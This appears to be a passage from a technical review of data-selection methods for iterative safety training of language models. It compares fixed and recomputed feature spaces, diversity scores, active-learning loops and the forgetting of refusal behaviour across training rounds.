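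To support this choice, they followed a small sample of 20 pairs of responses through six DPO checkpoints and found that the similarity within each pair hardly changed. Chopra later measured an average cosine of 0.98 near the final layer in supervised safety training, but examples can still change neighbours at that level of similarity.

REAL embeds responses without their prompts. In its plots, embeddings of the prompt and response together changed more during DPO than embeddings of the response alone. Omitting the prompt is reasonable when comparing two responses to the same prompt, but it would be a poor way to measure coverage of a whole pool. "I can't help with that" would get the same vector whether it answered a request for bomb-making instructions or a harmless chemistry question.

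REAL generally favours dissimilar responses. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, Zhang and colleagues sorted the existing pairs by similarity and trained Llama 2 7B on the less similar half. An automatic judge preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's 72 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent after training on a random half and 66 percent after training on the more similar half. The paper gives a margin of error of 0.74 percentage points, but a test on 100 prompts has a margin of about 7.4 points, so these differences could be due to chance.

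GPT-4's labels matched the original labels more often when the two responses were dissimilar, which suggests that these pairs contain fewer labelling errors. But a safety team may want labels for close calls, and REAL would tend to leave these out because the two responses probably have similar vectors.

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, choose prompts as well as responses. Their method, BAL-PM, repeatedly selects the comparison with the highest value of

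$$U(x,y_1,y_2)+\beta\,e(x)$$

Here $U$ is the disagreement among several small networks that predict which response people will prefer, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the diversity term $e(x)$. That term estimates how much the prompt would add to the entropy, or spread, of the labelled prompts:

$$e(x)=\log D(x)-\frac1d\,\psi(n(x)+1)$$

$D(x)$ is twice the distance from prompt $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among all the prompts, labelled or not. $n(x)$ is the number of labelled prompts within a distance $D(x)/2$ of $x$, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm.

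The small networks and the diversity term both take their features from a frozen language model, so Melo and colleagues compute the features and $D(x)$ only once. After each batch of labels, they retrain the small networks and update the counts $n(x)$. The uncertainty score therefore responds to new labels, but retraining cannot separate two responses that have the same frozen vector.

As printed, the formula gives existing labels very little weight. With 4,096 dimensions, going from no labelled neighbours to ten lowers $e(x)$ by about 0.0007, the same as reducing $D(x)$ by 0.07 percent. The term would mostly favour prompts in sparse parts of the pool, even if the team had already labelled their neighbours. BAL-PM avoided repeating prompts in practice, so the code may weight the number of labelled neighbours differently.

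BAL-PM needed 33 percent fewer labels than random selection to train an equally good model of preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, and 68 percent fewer when tested on news summaries. Selecting by uncertainty alone did no better than random on the Reddit data, and about 30 percent of the prompts in its batches were repeats. The data held about 93,000 comparisons but only about 14,000 different prompts, so some of BAL-PM's advantage may come from not repeating prompts, which a team could do without any features.

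These results concern how well the preference model predicts human choices, not how a language model behaves after training. In the later *ActiveUltraFeedback* experiments, DPO on the most uncertain comparisons gave worse results than DPO on randomly selected ones, but those experiments didn't test a diversity term like BAL-PM's.

Melo and colleagues also warn that nonsensical prompts can get high diversity scores if they are spread across the feature space. A safety team can't simply filter out such prompts, because some attacks look like nonsense.

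### Gradients from a small proxy model

Gradient features can also stay fixed if they come from a model that is not in training. In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) compute them with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model they use without further training. They scale each gradient to unit length, reduce it to 1,024 dimensions by random projection, and call the Vendi score of the resulting vectors G-Vendi. Computing the gradient requires a response but no human preference.

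"Prismatic Synthesis" trained more than 300 models on datasets of synthetic mathematics problems and language inference questions, then checked which diversity measures predicted accuracy on tests unlike the training data. In mathematics, the rank correlation with accuracy was 0.90 for G-Vendi and 0.75 for a Vendi score based on a text encoder 14 times as large as the model used for G-Vendi. In language inference, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.84. The datasets came from common pools, which helped to keep their quality similar.

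A second experiment shows how much the choice of fixed space can matter. Jung and colleagues built one mathematics dataset from 10,000 example problems and 100 fictional personas, and another from 100 example problems and 10,000 personas. The first had more varied reasoning, while the second had more varied topics and phrasing. The table gives results for samples of 10,000 problems, with performance as a percentage of that achieved by a model trained on the full pool.

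| Dataset | Performance on unfamiliar tests | G-Vendi | Vendi score from the text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied reasoning | 54.8 | 63.2 | 22.0 |
| Varied personas | 38.2 | 51.9 | 24.5 |

The text encoder ranked the datasets in the wrong order. A safety team faces a similar choice between covering many harmful topics and covering many ways of getting around a refusal. These experiments don't show which of the two a gradient space would favour.

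Jung and colleagues also changed the proxy model. On sets of 10,000 mathematics problems, scores from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the original scores, compared with only 0.81 for scores from the base version of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B are two checkpoints of one model, so this is direct evidence that post-training can change how a gradient-based score ranks whole datasets. The base version also predicted performance less well, with a correlation of 0.77 compared with 0.90 for the instruct version. A team that wants to freeze a checkpoint should therefore consider an instruction-tuned one, although the best choice could differ for safety data.

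Different diversity measures can also disagree on the same fixed gradients. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) measures diversity at a single base checkpoint as one minus the average cosine similarity between gradients. If 50 gradients point one way and 50 point exactly the opposite way, this measure is about 1, almost the same as for 100 gradients at right angles to each other. The Vendi score would be 1 in the first case and 100 in the second.

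*Spokes* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) selects data to maximise G-Vendi directly. Comparing all subsets is impossible, so the method gives every example a weight, adjusts the weights to raise the score, and keeps the examples with the largest weights. In the paper's tests, this raised gradient diversity far more than the same procedure raised diversity in a text encoder's space.

They applied the method to pretraining data with a small fixed proxy, then trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. The table shows average scores on ten tests for the two source collections.

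| Selection | DCLM | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.5 | 45.1 |
| Diversity only | 52.9 | 45.6 |
| Quality only | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Quality and diversity | 54.0 | 46.5 |

Diversity alone gained only about half a point, which could easily be noise if each figure comes from one training run. The larger gains came from combining diversity with a quality score. In safety training, a measure of what the model still gets wrong could replace the quality score.

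Lee and colleagues save computation by taking gradients from only the last few layers of the proxy. A team should test such shortcuts, because the number of layers needed can differ between models. For Qwen3-0.6B-Base, similarities computed from the last two layers had a rank correlation of 0.93 with those from the full gradients. For Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the correlation was 0.26 with two layers and 0.92 with three.

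### Fixed clusters with fresh scores

A hybrid method uses fixed features to keep the selection diverse and the current model to decide where labels are most needed. *Batch Active Learning at Scale* (Citovsky, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early version for image classification, called Cluster-Margin. It first trains a network on a small random set of labelled images, then embeds the whole pool with that network and clusters the embeddings. The clusters then stay the same, so the fixed feature space comes from an early checkpoint of the model being trained.

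In each later round, Cluster-Margin does three things:

1. It uses the current model to compute each image's margin, the difference between the two highest class probabilities. A small margin means the model is unsure.
2. It keeps the images with the smallest margins, ten times as many as it plans to label in the main experiments.
3. It takes one of these images at random from each cluster in turn, beginning with the smallest cluster, until the batch is full.

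Citovsky and colleagues tested Cluster-Margin, which clusters the pool only once, on 9 million images. With batches of 100,000 labels, it reached the best result of plain margin sampling with 71 percent of the labels. It matched BADGE with 66 percent and k-centre selection with 53 percent, although both of those methods use the current model's features. However, Citovsky and colleagues split the pool into random parts to make BADGE and k-centre selection fast enough, which may have made those methods worse. The comparison shows that clustering once can work well, but not that old features are as good as new ones.

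Because Cluster-Margin selects examples with small margins, it could, like BADGE, miss mistakes that the model makes confidently, even a whole cluster of misjudged harmful requests. *Is margin all you need?* (2022) describes a simple alternative that chooses half of each batch by margin and half at random, which gives confident mistakes some chance of being selected. A safety team can also estimate each cluster's error rate by having people judge the current model's responses to a random sample of the cluster's prompts.

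Suppose a team has four clusters and 5,000 labels per round. It first labels 250 random examples from each cluster, 1,000 in total, to estimate how often the current model responds badly in each. It then divides the other 4,000 labels among the clusters in proportion to those rates.

| Cluster | Error rate, round two | Labels, round two | Error rate, round three | Labels, round three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
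| Violence | 5% | 650 | 10% | 1,250 |
| Fraud | 10% | 1,050 | 5% | 750 |
| Hacking | 15% | 1,450 | 5% | 750 |
| Requests framed as fiction | 20% | 1,850 | 20% | 2,250 |

In round two, the error rates add up to 50 points, so each point adds 80 extra labels. Fraud gets 800 of these on top of its first 250. In round three, the rates add up to 40 points, so each point adds 100. The clusters haven't changed, but labels shift from fraud and hacking, where the model has improved, to violence, where it may have forgotten some of what it learned.

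The fiction cluster needs a closer look because 1,850 labels did not change its error rate. The annotators may disagree about these requests, or the fixed features may have merged two different problems. Suppose half the cluster is short stories with an error rate of 10 percent, and the other half is role-play with an error rate of 30 percent. Dividing the cluster's 2,250 labels in proportion to error rate would give about 560 to stories and 1,690 to role-play. *D-CALM* (2023), a text classification method, makes this kind of adjustment by splitting clusters into subclusters as labelling continues. Splitting works only if the fixed features distinguish the two groups. If they don't, the team needs different features or a person to separate the groups.

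The error rates are also uncertain. With 250 random examples and a true rate of 10 percent, the standard error is about 2 points, so the rise in the violence cluster could be partly noise. The team should exclude labels it selected for difficulty from these estimates, because they would make the error rate look too high. It may also want to weight clusters by size or severity, since this rule gives a rare, minor problem as many labels as a common, serious one with the same error rate.

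### The price of computing features once

Fixed features save computation, but a team may need more labels if they lead to worse choices. Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2024), in *Feature Alignment*, measured this for image classification. They compared three approaches:

- Standard selection fine-tunes the whole network after every batch of labels and chooses the next batch with it.
- Fixed-feature selection computes features once with the pretrained network, then retrains only a small classifier on top of them.
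- ASVP, their own method, starts with fixed features but recomputes them with a fine-tuned network when it estimates that the old ones are holding selection back.

The table shows the average percentage of labels each approach saved compared with random selection. A negative number means the approach needed more labels than random selection.

| Selection rule and dataset | Standard | Fixed features | ASVP |
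|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, ImageNet | 30.3 | 25.2 | 34.4 |
| Margin, CIFAR-10 | 40.2 | 19.9 | 32.5 |
| k-centre, CIFAR-10 | 12.4 | −54.8 | 11.1 |
| k-centre, CIFAR-100 | −13.9 | −56.5 | −26.2 |
| k-centre, Pets | −4.1 | −38.6 | −46.3 |

Margin sampling lost some of its advantage with fixed features, but k-centre selection lost far more. On CIFAR-10, k-centre selection went from needing 12 percent fewer labels than random selection to needing 55 percent more. This is a risk for teams that plan to use coverage alone in a fixed space. Even with standard selection, which uses fresh features, k-centre selection was worse than random on two of the three datasets.

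ASVP sometimes also changes how it trains the final network, so its gains don't all come from updating features. In a separate test with margin sampling, Wen and colleagues changed only the features. Updating them raised the saving from 23.6 to 31.4 percent on CIFAR-10, from 1.4 to 7.0 percent on CIFAR-100 and from 23.5 to 27.0 percent on Pets. When they updated the features mattered less than whether they did. On CIFAR-10, updating at any of six points between 200 and 1,200 labels gave savings of 31 to 36 percent.

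On ImageNet with margin sampling, selection took 97.3 hours with the standard approach, 1.5 with fixed features and 9.2 with ASVP. The total cost of labels and computation was $8,752 with the standard approach, $9,094 with fixed features and $8,690 with ASVP, compared with $14,400 for random selection. Fixed features cut selection time by 98 percent but still cost slightly more overall than the standard approach. When labels are expensive, as they are in safety training, needing even slightly more of them can cancel the savings in computation.

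Wen and colleagues also examined which differences in selection hurt performance. As the number of labels grew, selection with fixed features increasingly picked examples that the fine-tuned network already classified confidently and correctly. Selecting only these examples was worse than choosing at random. The small classifier was up to date with every label, but it could not use distinctions that only the fine-tuned network had learned. This is direct evidence for the main objection to fixed features. Other differences were harmless, because some of the examples that only the fine-tuned network would have chosen were very hard to learn, and adding them didn't help.

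Later evidence from language models is less clear. When Tang and colleagues (2026) re-embedded mathematics data before every epoch, they found only small in-domain gains and mixed results out of domain. They selected training data from examples that already had answers, so their tests didn't measure how many human labels each approach would need.

A team can make the comparison on its own preference data without paying for new labels. It can take 10,000 labelled pairs from a past round, hide the labels, and choose one set of 2,000 pairs with fixed features, another with features from the checkpoint from the start of that round, and a third at random. It then trains that checkpoint on each set with its labels restored, using several random seeds, and has people judge the trained models on prompts from every harm category. The 10,000 pairs should be a random sample of that round's pool, because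 pairs that an earlier method selected could favour the features it used.

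## What is known from repeated safety training

Developers have published accounts of repeated safety training since at least 2022. They explain why a team should collect new responses in each round, but collecting responses is different from recomputing a coverage score.

### Developers renew the responses

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic described updating their models weekly. They collected new human comparisons of the models' responses, then trained new reward models and language models. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), the aim was to correct reward models that had been trained on too few high-scoring responses to rate them reliably.

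In its 2023 paper *Llama 2*, Meta gave a similar reason for gathering comparisons of the newest model's responses before each new round of training. The chat model's responses changed as it improved, and a reward model that had not been trained on the new kind of response could quickly become inaccurate. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta ran six rounds, each with new preference labels and demonstrations.

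In both the Anthropic and the Llama 2 work, annotators wrote the prompts themselves, so there was no fixed pool from which to select prompts by coverage score. For Llama 3, Meta measured similarity to remove near-duplicate demonstrations, but it clustered the dialogues with RoBERTa, a separate text encoder, so training Llama 3 could not make those features go out of date.

New responses can also help when a reward model supplies the labels. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) reports that DPO on an existing safety dataset improved when the researchers generated new responses and labelled them with a reward model. Its safety rate was then comparable to PPO's. Removing existing pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe also made the model much safer, but losing the pairs with two safe responses made it less helpful.

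### Whether to keep old labels

After collecting new responses, a team has to decide what to do with labels on the old ones. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested this choice in a simulation of RLHF. They trained a 410-million-parameter language model on general instructions, using reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human annotators, and its scores served as the true reward. In each of four iterations, they collected labels on responses to 1,000 instructions and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO. Most results come from eight random seeds.

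They varied three things that one iteration can pass to the next.

| What carries over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | Newest only, all, or a mixed sample of constant size | Keeping all did best |
| Reward models | Newest, average reward, lowest reward, or averaged parameters | Little difference with the smaller reward models |
| Language model | Restart from the supervised model, continue from the latest, or interpolate | Restarting was most reliable |

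After one iteration, the true reward became negative once the language model's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats. After four iterations, the true reward stayed positive at that divergence with all three ways of combining labels. Most of the improvement came in the first three iterations.

The result is a good reason to keep old labels, but it doesn't show that an old label is as useful as a new one. By the fourth iteration, the reward model trained on all the labels had four times as many as the one trained on only the newest. The mixed sample is a fairer test of age because it was the same size as the newest set, and it did only slightly better than that set. Most of the benefit of keeping old labels therefore probably came from having more labels in total.

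Wolf and colleagues also compared these options only in training that restarted the language model from the supervised checkpoint in every iteration. After each restart, the model initially produced the kind of response that the first labels described, so those labels stayed relevant. They could be less useful to a team that continues training from its latest model.

When each iteration started from the latest language model, the average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth iterations. Interpolating between the old starting point and the latest model led to steady improvement on average, but it did not fix the worst runs.

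Restarting each run from the supervised checkpoint also limits how far stored features can be from the current model's. Suppose each training run moves any example's features by at most $e$, after removing shared rotations and shifts. With restarts, the checkpoint's features are always within $e$ of the current model's, so by the earlier bound the covering radius is wrong by at most $2e$ in any round. If each run continues from the last, the features could be $4e$ away after four rounds, and the radius could be wrong by $8e$. A team that restarts therefore has good reason to store features from the supervised checkpoint rather than from a model trained from it. However, $e$ may still grow, since later runs train on more labels.

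Wolf and colleagues also compared the mixed sample with one that covered every instruction exactly once. In the mixed sample, the same instruction could appear several times, with responses from different iterations. If that sample took a random quarter of the labels from each of four iterations, it would have included about 68 percent of the instructions. Including all of them made little difference. However, a random sample that misses a third of general instructions still contains most kinds of instruction, whereas the problem for a safety team is having no labels for a whole category.

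Stored features would stay accurate if the model stopped changing after enough rounds. Wolf and colleagues discuss a theorem that guarantees convergence when a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the responses. PPO generally doesn't meet this condition, because a slight change in reward can lead to a very different language model. So a team should keep checking its features even if the last few rounds changed them very little.

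### How one selection affects the next

The examples a team chooses in one round also affect the model that the next round starts from. Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026), in *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning*, claim that selection methods that do best in one stage of supervised fine-tuning can slow later stages and cause more forgetting.

Their theoretical argument is simple. Write the next stage's loss as $\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H(\theta-\theta^*)$, where $\theta^*$ is the best set of parameters for that stage and $H$ describes how the loss curves around it. If the current selection has average gradient $g$, a training step of size $\eta$ changes the next stage's loss by approximately

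$$-\eta\,g^\top H(\theta-\theta^*)$$

Two selections can improve the current task equally and still have different values of this quantity. Suppose the current task depends only on the first of two parameters, and the next stage requires both to fall by 1. With $H=I$ and $\eta=0.1$, a selection with gradient (1, 1) reduces the next stage's loss from 1 to 0.81. A selection with gradient (1, −1) improves the current task by the same amount but raises the next stage's loss to 1.01.

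The experimental evidence is much weaker, because the paper doesn't make clear whether its numbers come from real training runs or from a simulation. It describes the model only as "an 8B-class open LLM", lists "candidate datasets" such as OpenHermes or UltraChat, and reports results under "LoRA-style adaptation dynamics". Its appendix explains what the "intended implementation" evaluates.

The reported numbers are also inconsistent. The paper defines a method's "myopia gap" as the difference between its ranks for short-term and long-term performance among the seven selection methods, divided by six. The table below applies this formula to the scores the paper reports when each method selects 25 percent of the data. LHAS, the paper's own method, adds terms for coverage and future tasks.

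| Method | Short-term rank | Long-term rank | Gap by the formula | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradients | 1 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Utility and diversity | 2 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Highest loss | 3 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| LHAS | 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Quality | 5 | 5 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Diversity | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Random | 7 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

Averaging ranks over seeds or training stages could explain small differences, but probably not these. The claim that selecting by diversity causes less forgetting than selecting by gradient size (4.3 points against 9.4) is therefore best treated as a hypothesis. Even if it is correct, the comparison provides no evidence about stale features, because Yang and colleagues specify a frozen embedding space for the diversity method.

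### Three selection methods for safety

Three recent methods deal with safety more directly. They select different things and take their information from different checkpoints.

| Method | What it selects | Source of the information | When it is updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOG-DPO | Labelled preference pairs | The model before DPO | Never |
| Gradient filtering | Ordinary fine-tuning examples | The current model | At every batch |
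| Google's labelling loop | Advertisements for experts to label | The latest classifier | After each fine-tuning run |

#### DOG-DPO

Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, choose a diverse subset of existing safety preferences before a single DPO run. The feature for each pair starts from the difference between its two responses:

$$z=h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)$$

Here $h$ is the average of the final layer's hidden states over the response. The method finds the main directions of these differences in the largest dataset and adds directions specific to each of the others. It then measures how far each pair extends along every direction and squares the results. It selects pairs to maximise a log-determinant score over these squared values, with some preference for large values.

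Squaring discards the sign, which matters for safety. Suppose one pair trains the model to refuse a request for a weapon, with $z=(2,0)$, and another trains it to answer a harmless question about weapons, with $z=(-2,0)$. Along the directions from the largest dataset, both have the feature $(4,0)$, so the method would treat the second pair as a duplicate of the first. A team that labelled only the first kind could end up with a model that refuses too much.

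The method also gives less weight to pairs that are unusual for their own dataset. This protects it from noise but could exclude a rare attack.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a pool of 259,000 pairs from five datasets. The table shows the average percentage of attacks that each model resisted on four benchmarks.

| Selection | Gemma 3 1B, 10,000 pairs | Gemma 3 1B, 30,000 pairs | Llama 3.2 3B, 10,000 pairs | Llama 3.2 3B, 30,000 pairs |
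|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.88 | 69.20 | 80.95 | 81.13 |
| k-means clusters | 71.30 | 74.85 | 90.71 | 89.83 |
| DOG-DPO without the diversity term | 72.70 | 76.90 | 90.83 | 96.08 |
| DOG-DPO | 76.50 | 77.25 | 95.63 | 96.57 |
| All 259,000 pairs | 74.38 | 74.38 | 97.68 | 97.68 |

The diversity term added 3.8 and 4.8 points with 10,000 pairs, but half a point or less with 30,000. This suggests that diversity matters most when labels are scarce. Some benchmarks have only 100 or 200 prompts, so the smaller gains could easily be due to chance.

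The results support using features from the starting model for one selection. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the same features would still give a good selection after two more rounds of DPO, and they chose among pairs that already had labels. Because the features are squared, a team could adapt the method to unlabelled pairs, but it would have to find the main directions without knowing which response people prefer.

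#### Filtering by gradient size

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) address a different problem. They start with a model that already refuses harmful requests and fine-tune it on ordinary tasks, which tends to weaken its refusals. Their filter reduces this damage by leaving out some training examples.

For each batch, one filter computes every example's loss with the current model and discards examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the average. It then computes the gradients of the rest and keeps 20 percent of the batch for training, choosing the examples whose gradient lengths are closest to the median. The filter stores nothing between batches, so nothing goes out of date. It increases computation by 51 percent.

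Three models were each trained on general instructions, then mathematics, then medical questions, then reading comprehension. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the four stages.

| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random examples | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| Examples with gradients of moderate length | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

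Random selection is the better baseline, because training on fewer examples also changes the model less.

In a separate experiment, Bach and colleagues computed gradient lengths only once, with the starting model, and trained on 3,000 of 15,000 general instructions. For Qwen2.5-7B, harmful requests succeeded 18.4 percent of the time after training on the instructions with the longest gradients, 12.7 percent after training on a random selection, and 5.8 percent after training on those with moderate gradients. Lengths from the starting model were therefore still useful over three epochs. The two experiments used different data and training settings, so comparing them can't show whether recomputing the lengths helped.

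A team should not use this filter to choose safety labels. On ordinary tasks, a long gradient often came from an example whose very short answer conflicted with the model's usual style. On a safety example, a long gradient may mean that the model is about to comply with a dangerous request, which is the behavior the team wants to correct. The filter also has no diversity rule, since it uses only the length of each gradient, not its direction.

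#### Google's labelling loop

The third method chooses what people should label. In Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Google presents a way to train classifiers that detect unsafe advertisements. A blog summary by joejoe1313 (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describes the loop as follows:

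1. A language model labels a large pool of advertisements as safe or unsafe.
2. Clustering finds places where examples with opposite labels overlap.
3. Experts label examples from these confusing areas.
4. Google fine-tunes the model on the expert labels and searches for new disagreements.

According to the summary, the loop can cut training data by a factor of up to 10,000 without making the model worse. The search for disagreements uses the latest model's labels, so it reflects what the model has learned even if the clustering vectors are old.

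The loop stops when agreement between the model and the experts levels off. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If 1 percent of advertisements are unsafe, a model that labels every advertisement safe agrees with the experts 99 percent of the time, but its kappa is zero. Unlike a coverage score, kappa measures learning directly.

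Like BADGE and Cluster-Margin, the loop can miss mistakes that the model makes with high confidence, such as always labeling a new scam as safe. The experts should therefore also see a few random examples from each cluster.

None of these three sets of experiments compares stale and fresh coverage scores on safety feedback. DOG-DPO uses one set of features for one round, the gradient filter doesn't measure coverage, and Google's loop changes both its labels and its model in every iteration.

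### Refusal may bring unlike prompts together

Safety training could change distances in a way that training on mathematics does not, because it teaches the model to give very similar responses to very different requests. For example, the model may respond to both a request for a phishing email and a request for a bomb recipe with "I can't help with that."

For one kind of activation feature, there is a mathematical reason to expect those prompts to move closer together. Let $h$ be the vector that enters the final matrix $W$ at the last token of the prompt. The model's probabilities for the first token of its response are $\text{softmax}(Wh)$. If two prompts produce exactly the same probabilities, then

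$$W(h_1-h_2)=c\,\mathbf 1$$

for some number $c$, because adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, there will normally be no nonzero vector that $W$ turns into a constant. In that case, $h_1=h_2$. A model that began every refusal with exactly the same probabilities would therefore give all the refused prompts the same feature, whatever their topic.

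Real models only approximate this. If an unlikely token has probability $10^{-6}$ after one prompt and $10^{-9}$ after another, the model behaves practically the same, but the token's scores can differ by about 7, so the two prompts can still have quite different vectors. The argument also doesn't apply to middle layers or to an average over all the prompt's tokens. Safety training may draw harmful prompts together enough to affect coverage, but this is a hypothesis. Chopra measured how far activations moved when a model learned to refuse, but not whether different kinds of harmful request moved towards one another.

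If the hypothesis is right, stale and fresh features would lead to different mistakes. Suppose a team has labelled many fraud requests but none about violence. The stale features keep the two topics apart, so the team labels some violence requests, which may waste labels if the model has already learned to refuse them. The fresh features place the topics together, so the fraud labels appear to cover violence as well. This is a fair description of the model's current refusals, but the team may never label the violence requests it needs to find out whether the model still refuses them when they are reworded.

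A team can test for this with a few hundred prompts from each harm category. At both the old and new checkpoints, the team computes the average distance between prompts from different harm categories and divides it by the average distance between harmful and harmless prompts. A large fall in this ratio would mean the harm categories have moved closer together relative to their distance from the harmless prompts. The team could then use features from a middle layer or a fixed encoder to keep its labels spread across topics.

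### A covered category can be forgotten

Bach and colleagues' results show that models can lose safety behaviour. Harmful requests succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B about 2 percent of the time before fine-tuning, and an average of 36.7 percent of the time over the four stages of ordinary training on all examples. Any examples that had originally taught the model to refuse would still count as covered, even after this loss.

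Ordinary skills can decline in the same way. When Bach and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, its accuracy on the mathematics problems from an earlier stage fell by 32.5 points. With their filter, it fell by 2.5 points.

Meta noticed a milder case between rounds of Llama 2's training. In one round, it trained only on the best responses from the round before, and the model became worse at writing rhyming poems. Later rounds included the best responses from all earlier rounds. The problem concerned poetry rather than safety, and Meta found it by reading responses.

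These results don't show that safety training on one harm category makes a model forget another, but a coverage rule could make this more likely. Suppose a team collects 5,000 labels per round, and 500 of the first round's labels are about fraud, which is enough to cover the category. The rule then assigns all the labels in rounds two and three to other categories. If the team trains only on the newest labels, fraud makes up 10 percent of the training data in round one and none of it afterwards. If it trains on all the labels, fraud still makes up 3.3 percent in round three. Keeping old labels in the training data is therefore especially important for a team that selects new ones by coverage.

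In every round, the team should also test the current model on held-out prompts from each category. If the model gets clearly worse at handling fraud prompts, the team can leave the old fraud labels out of the labelled set when it next computes coverage. Fraud will then appear uncovered, and the selection rule will select new fraud prompts for labelling.
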